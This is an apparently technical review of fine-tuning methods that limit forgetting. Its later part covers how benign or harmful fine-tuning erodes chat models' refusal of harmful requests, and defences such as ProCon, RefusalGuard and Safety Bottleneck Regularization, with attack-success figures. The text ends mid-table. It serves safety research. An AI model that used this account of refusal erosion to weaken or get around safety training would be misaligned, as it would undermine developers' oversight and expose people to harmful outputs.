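Freezing most of a network may still leave a lot of forgetting. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 12-layer text model learned several language tasks in turn. Forgetting stayed high with ten or eleven layers frozen, and fell to 3.1% only when the researchers froze all 12 and trained the 592,000 parameters outside them. The sharp drop came once roughly 95% of the parameters were frozen, although this was an exploratory comparison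 with three runs per setting. LoRA on every layer also kept forgetting low, at 2.6%, but its final average accuracy across the tasks was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning, which forgot more.

Freezing may work mainly by making the model learn less. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers tried freezing many different parts of models while training them on new facts, and tracked how many old facts the models kept. The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever part they had frozen. If freezing protected old facts by shielding the place that stores them, the choice of part should have mattered more. Self-distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, preserved old facts as well as freezing did without reducing what the model learned, so the trade-off does not apply to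 every method.

Freezing can also apply to parts of a layer. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues) freezes individual rows of W_down in the feed-forward block, which computes W_down σ(W_up x). Row j produces coordinate j of the block's output, so if that row is frozen, the block's contribution to that coordinate changes only when the block's input changes. LoKI scores each row on MMLU questions by scaling the row's contribution from zero to its actual value in seven steps and averaging the gradient of the model's answer over those steps. In each layer, it then trains the rows that most often score lowest and freezes everything else.

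Wang and colleagues give every layer the same number of trainable rows. High-scoring and low-scoring rows clustered in the same layers, so a single ranking across the network would concentrate training there, and in their experiments such imbalance made forgetting worse. The scores are incomplete, because a row that contributes little to MMLU answers may matter for something MMLU does not test. A row that contributed little before training can also write large values into its coordinate afterwards, and later layers will read them.

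### Penalising distance from the original weights

L2-SP replaces the freeze with a penalty. Training minimises

L_task(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the set of original weights. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls weights towards zero, which for a trained network means pulling them away from what it has learned. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed L2-SP as the standard baseline for adapting image networks and gave evidence that it retains the features learned on the original data. A refinement that weights each parameter by its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the network's outputs depend on it, did not improve accuracy on the new task.

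L2-SP penalises equal changes in weights equally, even when their effects on the output are very different. Suppose an output number is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a typical input is (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to w₁ raises the output by 1, while adding 0.1 to w₂ raises it by only 0.01. Because the penalty is the same for both, L2-SP resists some harmless changes and allows some harmful ones.

Keeping a model close to its starting point can even help an unwanted trait spread. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a fondness for cats, from seemingly unrelated training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA adapters of rank 128 and 256 barely acquired such a trait from 10,000 examples. With a tuned penalty on their weights, they acquired it about as strongly as, or more strongly than, a rank-8 adapter without the penalty. This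 penalty pulls the adapted model towards the original, as L2-SP does in full fine-tuning. So a small change in weights is not evidence that fine-tuning left everything else unchanged.

### Freezing, penalising and restoring the same layers

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, compared three ways to protect the same layers: freezing them, applying a penalty to them, and training without protection and then restoring their original weights. They continued training Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on web text in 32 languages from five language families. They trained one model on all the languages together, using 25 billion tokens, and five others on one family each, using 5 billion tokens each.

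To choose the layers, they took the jointly trained model and moved a group G of layers part of the way back to the original:

θ_G(α) = θ_G⁰ + α(θ_G^new − θ_G⁰)

With α = 1 the group keeps its new weights, and with α = 0 it returns to the old ones. A window of six layers with α = 0 was then moved through the network. Restoring layers 10 to 15 (counting from 0) improved reading comprehension by 5.9 percentage points but lowered translation by 3.5 points on ChrF, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Restoring layers 5 to 10 improved comprehension by 4.1 points and translation by 0.75. Restoring layers 27 to 32 barely changed comprehension but lowered translation by 18.5 points.

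They used layers 10 to 15 for the comprehension experiments and layers 5 to 10 for translation, with these average results:

| Model | Comprehension (%) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| All languages together | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| All languages together, layers restored | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| One family each, no protection | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| One family each, layers frozen | 71.1 | 43.1 |
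| One family each, L2-SP on the layers | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| One family each, layers restored | 71.2 | 45.2 |

The freeze, the penalty and the later repair performed equally well on comprehension, within statistical uncertainty. All three beat both the original model and unprotected training. They reduced language learning only slightly, with perplexity on the training languages at about 7.6, compared with 7.3 without protection and 10.2 in the original model. But the models trained on one language family had lost almost nothing even without protection. The severe loss came from joint training, where the researchers tested only the repair, which recovered about 60% of the loss.

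On translation, by contrast, freezing or penalising the chosen layers slightly lowered the average score, while restoring them after training raised it. Ahuja and Blevins suggest that the chosen layers needed to change for translation to improve, or that a constraint during training alters how the remaining layers adapt, whereas restoring layers afterwards keeps the other layers' unconstrained updates. Either way, restoring layers in a finished model was a poor guide to which layers to freeze during training.

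The gains in comprehension also did not extend to 22 related languages outside the training data. The original model averaged 65.2% on them, the unprotected family models 62.6%, and the three protected versions between 63.6% and 63.8%, so protection recovered less than half of the loss.

The right layers to freeze or restore can depend heavily on the model. The model trained on Austronesian languages returned nothing for 57.5% of translation requests, and freezing layers 5 to 10 did not help. Restoring layers 27 to 32 had badly damaged translation in the jointly trained model, but here it cut the share of empty answers to 7.0% and raised the translation score from 25.0 to 40.3. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to 7.95, so restoring these layers also undid some of the language learning.

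These results all come from one model and one untuned penalty coefficient. The researchers also chose layers 10 to 15 using the same comprehension benchmark as in the final comparison, though on a different version of the model.

### Anchoring features at several depths

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, asked whether distance in weights was the right thing to penalise. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on ten image tasks, including car models, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, then tested each model on the other tasks. Their measure was linear-probe accuracy. They froze the fine-tuned image encoder, trained a new linear classifier on its outputs for the other task, and compared the result with the same procedure on the original encoder:

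Δ_LP = (probe accuracy after fine-tuning) − (probe accuracy before)

A negative value is what they call concept forgetting.

CLIP can also classify images without a new classifier, by comparing the image's vector with vectors for the class names. But fine-tuning the image encoder alone can misalign the two sets of vectors. If it rotated every image vector in the same way, the comparison would fail, but a new linear classifier could separate the classes as easily as before. Δ_LP therefore measures whether the information is still available, but not whether the model can still use it the way it used to, which is the same gap as between readable and causal features.

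Their method is called LDIFS, for ℓ₂ distance in feature space. It minimises

L_task(θ) + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ_new(xᵢ) − Φ_old(xᵢ)‖²

where the sum runs over the N training images. Φ(x) joins together the hidden states from five depths of the network, each scaled to length 1. In the main model, each depth supplies 50 tokens of 768 numbers, so Φ has 192,000 entries. The scaling stops a layer with large hidden states from dominating the penalty, but it also means that a change in the overall size of a layer's hidden states costs nothing.

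The table shows five of the ten tasks and the mean over all ten. "Elsewhere" is Δ_LP averaged over the other tasks, in percentage points. All three methods started with a classifier already trained on the new task.

| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Elsewhere | Accuracy, L2-SP | Elsewhere | Accuracy, LDIFS | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 85.0 | −0.6 | 83.9 | +0.5 | 85.3 | −0.2 |
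| Satellite images | 98.9 | −3.8 | 98.2 | −0.9 | 98.2 | +1.3 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5 | −0.9 | 95.0 | +1.2 | 97.8 | +1.3 |
| House numbers | 97.5 | −8.7 | 96.5 | −2.1 | 97.0 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.1 | −0.9 | 80.8 | −0.1 | 82.2 | +0.4 |
| Mean of ten | 91.6 | −2.6 | 90.7 | +0.3 | 91.7 | +0.9 |

L2-SP eliminated the average loss on other tasks, but it lowered accuracy on the new task by almost a point. LDIFS did slightly better on the other tasks and did not lower average accuracy on the new one. Part of the protection came from the trained classifier. Fine-tuning without a penalty lost an average of 2.6 points on other tasks when it started from the trained classifier, and 4.4 points when it started from the class-name vectors.

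Distance from the original model helps explain the difference. The LDIFS models ended further from it in weights than the L2-SP models did, but closer in features. The weight penalty had blocked weight changes that would have left the features intact, and some of those changes were useful for the task.

The gap widened when a model learned several tasks in a row. After the model trained on house numbers, then everyday objects, then aerial scenes, its accuracy on house numbers was 6.5 points below its earlier best without a penalty, 4.5 points below with L2-SP and 0.4 points below with LDIFS.

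Mukhoti and colleagues applied the penalty only to images from the new task, but a model fine-tuned on satellite images still kept its features close to the original on everyday objects and traffic signs. So, at least for image features, constraining activations on the inputs in S may also help preserve them on other inputs. The model forgot considerably more when they anchored only the last layer. One plausible reason is that earlier layers can change in ways that cancel out in the final output for satellite images but not for other kinds.

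Every anchor preserves whatever the original model had, including biases and other behaviour that a developer might have wanted to remove.

Feature distance is only a proxy for change in behaviour, and a model's features can move further while its behaviour changes less. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) studies language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and adds a training objective that makes them predict representations as well. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's hidden states on ordinary text had drifted further from the original than under standard fine-tuning. Yet forgetting on Wikipedia text was 43% to 58% lower on the three tasks where it was measured. The researchers interpret this to mean that the new objective redirected the change into directions that mattered for the task and had little effect on other outputs. The benefit did not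 show up on MMLU, where both methods kept the model within about half a point of its original score.

*CFA* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning in models that process images and text, anchors outputs directly. It records the original model's predictions on a fixed set of inputs and penalises the trained model for departing from them. This removes the need to guess which internal changes matter, but what the method preserves then depends entirely on the choice of inputs.

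### Anchoring a reward model trained on weak labels

An anchor on hidden states can serve another purpose when the training data are unreliable. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preference labels from a smaller, weaker reward model. Reward models score a language model's responses by how good people would judge them to be. This setup is a test case for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A strong model may learn the general idea of a good response from such labels, or it may learn the quirks of one dataset and the weak model's errors.

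Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model and adds λD to the loss for each response:

D = Σₜ mₜ‖h_new,ₜ − h_old,ₜ‖² / (d Σₜ mₜ)

Here t runs over tokens, d is the length of the hidden state, and mₜ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. The default version uses hidden states from the last layer.

Choosing which tokens a penalty covers also determines what fine-tuning can change freely. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to a model that controls a robot. The penalty covers every layer of the language network, but only at the positions that hold images and text.

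The main comparison used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which learned from the labels of one with 1 billion. They trained on one dataset of helpfulness preferences, HelpSteer3, and tested on it and on two others. The figures are gains in accuracy over the weak teacher, in percentage points:

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
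| LoRA with half the rank | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every form of restraint improved results on the two unfamiliar datasets, which supports the idea that unrestrained training had overfitted to the weak labels. ANCHOR did best on two of the three datasets and L2-SP on the third. The anchor also improved accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself, so restraining the hidden states did not stop the model from learning the task.

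Across all the models and datasets, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other ways of training on weak labels. But it could also reduce performance. A Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its weak teacher on Anthropic Helpful, while the version without an anchor nearly matched the teacher. Changing the anchor's layer or strength did not fix this. Le and colleagues attribute much of the remaining weakness on unfamiliar datasets to differences between the datasets, since it persisted even with correct labels.

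It is still unclear how strong the anchoring should be and which layers it should cover. Of the three strengths tested, 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, the weakest worked best on every measure, so the ideal strength may be lower still. Anchoring middle layers instead of the last one gave a slightly larger gain on UltraFeedback, 8.22 points, but only 4.42 on Anthropic Helpful. In the satellite experiment with LDIFS, by contrast, anchoring the last layer alone was not enough. The two tasks use the hidden states differently. A reward model always applies the same small scoring head to its last layer, whereas concept forgetting is tested on images from entirely different tasks.

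The frozen copy added about 14% to training time and nothing to the cost of running the finished model.

### Penalising new latents

All these anchors treat every direction in a hidden state alike. SAE-FT, the feature penalty that Morelli and colleagues designed for CLIP, is meant to restrict which features a model uses but not how strongly it uses them.

The method starts with an SAE trained on the original model's final image vectors. It is a Top-K SAE, whose encoder keeps the K largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiments, the vectors have 512 dimensions, the dictionary has 2,048 latents and K is 16. The SAE stays frozen during fine-tuning. Let r be an image's vector, s its list of latent activations and W_d the decoder, and let Δ stand for the fine-tuned value minus the original one. The first part of the penalty is the residual term:

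L_resid = ‖Δr − W_d Δs‖²

It is zero when the change in latents fully explains the change in the vector. Rearranging shows what it holds in place:

Δr − W_d Δs = (r_new − W_d s_new) − (r_old − W_d s_old)

Each bracket on the right is a reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the SAE misses. The term anchors this error and leaves the reconstructed part free to change, so it does not require a good reconstruction.

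Morelli and colleagues describe the term as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary. The span alone probably doesn't restrict changes, since 2,048 directions can easily fill a 512-dimensional space. The restriction comes from Top-K, which allows only 16 directions to contribute for any one image.

The second part penalises latents that were inactive in the original model:

L_new = (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ,new|

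Here p is the number of latents, and mₖ is 1 if latent k was active for this image in the original model and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't penalize dropping an old latent, but a Top-K encoder normally fills all K places, so a previously inactive latent takes its place and is penalized. The model can therefore learn with the least penalty by keeping the same K latents and changing their strengths.

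Suppose K is 2 and a picture of a fire engine activates "red paint" at 3 and "ladder" at 2. Fine-tuning can change these values to 1 and 4 without adding to this part of the penalty. If "wheel" replaces "red paint" at 0.5, the sum rises by 0.5.

In one of the researchers' real examples, the original model labelled a photograph of a pirate ship as a schooner. The strongest latent was associated with schooners and the second strongest with pirate ships. After SAE-FT, both were still active but their order was reversed, and the model labelled the photograph correctly.

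This form of preservation is loose, because a latent can lose most of its strength without penalty as long as it stays among the 16 largest. A version that penalised every change in activation strength had lower average accuracy on unfamiliar images.

### Total movement and feature turnover

Morelli and colleagues compared SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning, with a plain anchor λ‖Δr‖² on the same final vector, and with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured drift on its test images with the original SAE:

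| Model | Unexplained variance | CKA with original | Entropy of latents | Latent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.40 | 2.67 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.65 | 0.83 | 2.66 | 0.43 |
| Plain anchor | 0.23 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.36 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, unexplained variance was above 1, meaning the old dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately than their mean would. The overlap of 0.19 is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of 81% of the features, because the latents of a dictionary that no longer fits may not correspond to anything the model uses.

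The plain anchor's figures are easier to trust. A CKA of 1.00 does not rule out a rotation of the whole space, but a large rotation would have ruined the old dictionary's reconstructions, and unexplained variance rose only from 0.22 to 0.23. So the vectors had stayed close to where they were, yet a third of the active latents changed.

Both results can be true because the anchor limits only the length of the movement. Suppose an image's sixteenth-strongest latent has an activation of 0.50 and the seventeenth 0.48. A small movement can reverse their order, which replaces one with the other in the list of active latents. A movement of the same length that strengthens the top latent leaves the list unchanged. The plain anchor penalises both movements equally, so which one occurs depends on the task loss. SAE-FT penalises the swap more than the strengthening.

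The entropy column measures how evenly the active latents share the total activation. If the figures use natural logarithms, 2.63 corresponds to about 14 equally strong latents and 2.36 to about 11. SAE-FT kept more of the original latents than the plain anchor did but concentrated the activation on fewer of them. By this measure, it changed the balance among features more than any other method in the table. Whether it preserved more depends on whether the goal is to protect the presence of features or their strength.

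The researchers measured the overlap of 0.78 with the same SAE they had used in the penalty, so training had pushed directly towards a high score. A second SAE, trained separately on the original model, would be a fairer test.

### What the finer penalty adds

Accuracy provides a check that does not depend on the dictionary. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over four related image sets: artistic renditions, photographs chosen to be difficult, sketches, and a newly collected test set. The last two columns show F1, averaged over species, for separate models trained on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras. The final column is for photographs from cameras that were not in the training data.

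| Method | ImageNet | Four related sets | iWildCam | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 59.5 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT, best setting for iWildCam | 81.7 | 64.4 | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| Plain anchor | 82.8 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |

On the four related sets, SAE-FT beats ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points, and the plain anchor alone beats it by 5.4. Other crude constraints did about as well. A penalty on the sum of absolute changes averaged 64.3, and one that confined changes to the 16 directions of greatest variance averaged 64.5. On four further tasks, tested without more training, the ImageNet models scored 87.8% with either SAE-FT or the plain anchor, compared with 83.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Limiting the total movement seems to have preserved accuracy, and the choice of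 features made almost no difference.

iWildCam is the main exception. The original CLIP model performs very badly there, so it is a poor thing to stay close to. On new cameras, the plain anchor scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, while SAE-FT scored 2.5 points above it, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. Morelli and colleagues attribute the advantage to the freedom to reweight features. But on a set of satellite images that was also hard for the original model, SAE-FT and the plain anchor gave identical scores, so the evidence for that explanation rests mostly on one dataset.

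The finer penalty also depends on a good dictionary, which the plain anchor doesn't need. The researchers tried four other SAEs, with half or twice as many latents or with K set to 8 or 32. Each averaged between 60.7% and 62.4% over the four related sets, below the plain anchor's 64.5%. They had tuned the penalty's strength only for the default SAE, and retuning might close some of the gap.

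## Can a model keep its refusal behaviour while learning a new task?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused to help plan a robbery before fine-tuning. The model complied after LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

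The study covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, trained on five harmless datasets. In the seven main models, LoRA training on Alpaca raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by a median of 22 percentage points. Another set of general instructions had the same effect, and a set of coding instructions raised the share by 15 points. Training on mathematics or medical questions usually changed the compliance rate by a few points, although GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Three runs with the same model and data could differ by as much as 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a dataset is safe.

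### Where refusal weakens

A model that refuses less may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the distinction but act on it less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token of the fixed text that follows it. From that second position, the model computes the first token of its answer. They measured separation as

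d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless ones) / pooled standard deviation

and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's to get retention.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, and 0.87 in the others. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention just before the answer and the rise in compliance was −0.87.

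So the models' internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The distinction weakened just before the answer, where harmful requests moved towards the harmless side. Separation along the refusal direction fell to 0.43 of its original size in the models that refused less, and to 0.88 in the others. Part of this change is unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length also lost separation at that position. The result at the end of the request was also weaker for requests from unfamiliar sources, where median retention fell to 0.84 in the models that refused less.

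Some defences, such as GuardSpace, protect refusal by restricting weight updates. ProCon, RefusalGuard and Safety Bottleneck Regularization act on hidden states instead, but they hold different parts of those states fixed, on different inputs.

### ProCon: penalising the refusal reading

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how the refusal direction moves during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several checkpoints, they recomputed the direction by difference in means and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted throughout training, most sharply in the first epoch. The drift was strong in the deep layers of all three models, though in Qwen2 it peaked in the middle layers.

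Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in the reading along the original direction r:

L = L_task + α · average over examples of Σ |r·h_new − r·h_old|

The sum runs over every layer and every token of the training answer. Each layer has its own direction r, which stays fixed during training. One reason to fix it is that *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2025 study of refusal training, tried updating the direction during training and found the result too unstable.

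The penalty uses the reading along the original direction, while the drift measurement uses cosine similarity. Suppose the difference between the average harmful and harmless hidden states changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The reading is still 1, but the cosine similarity falls to 0.71. If the difference instead shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), the reading halves but the cosine similarity stays at 1. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't detect the kind of shrinkage that Cao and colleagues found. They found it at the token just before the answer, which the penalty leaves out because it starts at the answer's first token.

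With α at 0.1 or 0.2, ProCon reduced successful attacks without lowering task accuracy. Raising α to 1 or 2 reduced them further, but the models learned less of the task. Du and colleagues added a warm-up because drift was sharpest early in training. It applies the strong penalty at first, then switches to ordinary fine-tuning. The two Llama models needed about four epochs of warm-up and Qwen2 about sixteen.

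They also added 1,000 safety examples. Harmless training data mostly lie on one side of the refusal direction, so a penalty on those data alone does little to constrain how the model represents harmful requests. In terms of the general problem, the safety examples add harmful requests to S. Adding these examples also halved the number of warm-up epochs needed.

The table gives attack success, averaged over direct harmful requests and several kinds of disguised ones, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task. Both are percentages.

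| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Weak penalty, safety examples | 17.0 / 66.8 | 12.5 / 76.8 | 21.2 / 75.8 |
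| Warm-up, safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

None of these versions lowered the models' accuracy by more than half a point. On Llama 3, however, the weak penalty alone helped little, and most of the improvement came after Du and colleagues added the safety examples. For Llama 2, they also report a run with safety examples and no penalty, where the attack success rate was 35.3%. The penalty clearly helped on Llama 2, but they report no such run for Llama 3, so the penalty's share of the improvement there is unknown.

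Keeping a light penalty after the warm-up made no consistent difference. This suggests that a model loses refusal behaviour mostly during the early updates, and can learn the rest of the task without losing much more.

### RefusalGuard: keeping edits out of the refusal subspace

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave all the model's weights frozen. Their method learns a small edit to the hidden state at chosen layers and tokens:

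h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are matrices with few rows and b is a short vector, so the expression in brackets is a short vector too. Multiplying by Rᵀ writes it back into the hidden state. The training objective is

L = L_task + λ · Σ over layers of the average of ‖P_ref(h̃ − h)‖²

where the average covers the edited tokens of the training inputs. P_ref projects onto the subspace spanned by the original model's refusal cone, the region of directions that control refusal. The penalty applies only to the part of the edit inside that subspace.

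This design can protect refusal behaviour on inputs outside the training data. Every edit is a combination of the rows of R, so if those rows are perpendicular to the refusal subspace, the edit has no component in that subspace for any input. As with any method that relies on perpendicular directions, later layers can still turn a permitted edit into a change along a refusal direction. The method also assumes that the refusal subspace encodes little else, which other researchers dispute.

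To study drift, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard, with λ at 0.1, with the same kind of edits and no penalty:

| Measure | Original | No penalty | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between hidden state and its projection | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length of projection, relative to original | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift of the subspace | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
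| Share of the update inside the subspace | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The first two rows describe hidden states on harmful prompts. Subspace drift ranges from 0, when the original and re-estimated subspaces coincide, to 1, when they are perpendicular. It equals 1 − ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*/k, where the columns of B₀ and B_t are orthonormal bases for the original and re-estimated subspaces respectively, k is the dimension of each subspace, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of singular values.

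The cosine between a vector and its projection is the projection's length divided by the vector's length, so the 0.91 in the first row means that the subspace holds about 83% of the squared length. Four directions, out of thousands of dimensions, would then account for most of the hidden state on a harmful prompt. It seems unlikely that all of this concerns refusal, so the penalty may also be preserving much that is unrelated to it.

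RefusalGuard also preserved refusal when the training data were harmless. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with attack success given as a range over three sets of harmful requests:

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
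| General instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by about two points. Comparing it with LoRA probably overstates the penalty's effect, since the two methods also differ in what they train. In the drift experiment, where only the penalty differed, attack success fell from 41% to 12% and accuracy from 78.1% to 77.2%. The LoRA models also lost far more of their refusal behaviour than those of Cao and colleagues, whose Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on GSM8K or medical questions. The two studies used different training recipes and scoring, so the benefit of RefusalGuard may depend heavily on how much ordinary fine-tuning would have weakened refusal.

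The results after training on ten harmful examples are harder to believe. Attack success was 69% to 75% with LoRA and 1% to 2% with RefusalGuard. The RefusalGuard model reportedly refused at least 98% of requests, yet 21% to 33% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. A refusal should not receive such a rating, so at least one of these measures must be unreliable.

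RefusalGuard also seems to have preserved existing mathematical ability less well than LoRA. After the same training, it scored 67.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.0% for LoRA. The model would not have learned any mathematics from the ten harmful examples, so the gap reflects how well each method preserved what it could already do.

### Safety Bottleneck Regularization: anchoring the final hidden state

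Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that protecting a model's hidden states is futile if someone deliberately includes harmful examples in the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on such examples while penalising the distance between its hidden states and the original model's, across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Penalising the distance between the two models' weights failed in the same way. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

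Both penalties limited how far the model moved but not in which direction. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against general anchors than against ProCon or RefusalGuard, which specifically target the refusal reading.

Safety Bottleneck Regularization places its anchor at the end of the network:

L = L_task + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

The sum runs over K risky prompts, eight in the main experiments, and h is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model scores each possible next token t as h·w_t, where w_t is a fixed vector for that token. If h stays the same, so do all the scores, even if earlier layers change. If the anchor is at an earlier layer instead, the layers after it can still rebuild a harmful answer.

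Tests with the anchor at different layers of the 32-layer network supported this reasoning. The share of harmful answers was 76.8% with the anchor at layer 2 and 55.9% at layer 30, but only 5.8% at the last layer.

The argument covers only the first token of the answer to each anchored prompt, because each later token depends on a hidden state that the penalty does not cover. In practice, the protection extended much further. A single anchor prompt reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1,000 unseen requests from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to unseen harmful requests lying close to the anchor in the final layer, at an average squared distance of 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were sentences from film reviews, so the comparison doesn't show where a harmless question about poisons or weapons would lie.

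With 10% harmful examples in the training data, the method reduced harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%, averaged over four tasks. Average task performance was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. When harmful examples made up 30% of the data, the model gave harmful answers 7.3% of the time. Lu and colleagues say that the method does not directly defend against prompts designed to get past the finished model's refusals.

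The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it holds in place | On which inputs | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCon | One reading per layer | Answer tokens in the training data | All perpendicular directions |
| RefusalGuard | The part of each edit inside the refusal subspace | Edited tokens in the training data | The rest of the edit |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | The whole final hidden state | The last token of a few risky prompts | Earlier layers and all other inputs |

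These differences probably explain why ProCon worked better on every layer than on the last layer alone, while fixing the whole state needs only the last layer. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 28.8% of the time with ProCon on every layer and 48.3% with it on only the last. When one reading is fixed in the last layer, the model can still favour a harmful token through thousands of other directions. Fixing the whole last-layer state on a harmful prompt prevents this.

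### Does drift cause the loss of refusal?

Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of lost refusal, because their penalty reduced both drift and successful attacks. But a penalty on hidden states could also preserve refusal by restraining training in general. A fairer test would apply an equally strong penalty along another direction that the model uses. In the RefusalGuard experiments, every measure of drift worsened as attacks became more successful, but one would expect this whether drift was the cause or a side effect.

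Arditi and colleagues provide better evidence for a causal role, because they stopped models from refusing by removing the refusal direction without any fine-tuning. The timing in Cao and colleagues' runs is also consistent with a causal role. In the runs that ended with weaker refusal, retention just before the answer had already dropped to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. These results still leave the causal question open. Restoring the original reading in a fine-tuned model and checking whether refusals return would test it more directly.

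Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that models can refuse reliably after the direction has drifted. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. In one version, they trained the model on these written responses. In another, called distillation, they trained it to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. Over-refusal in the table is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

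| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Cosine with original direction |
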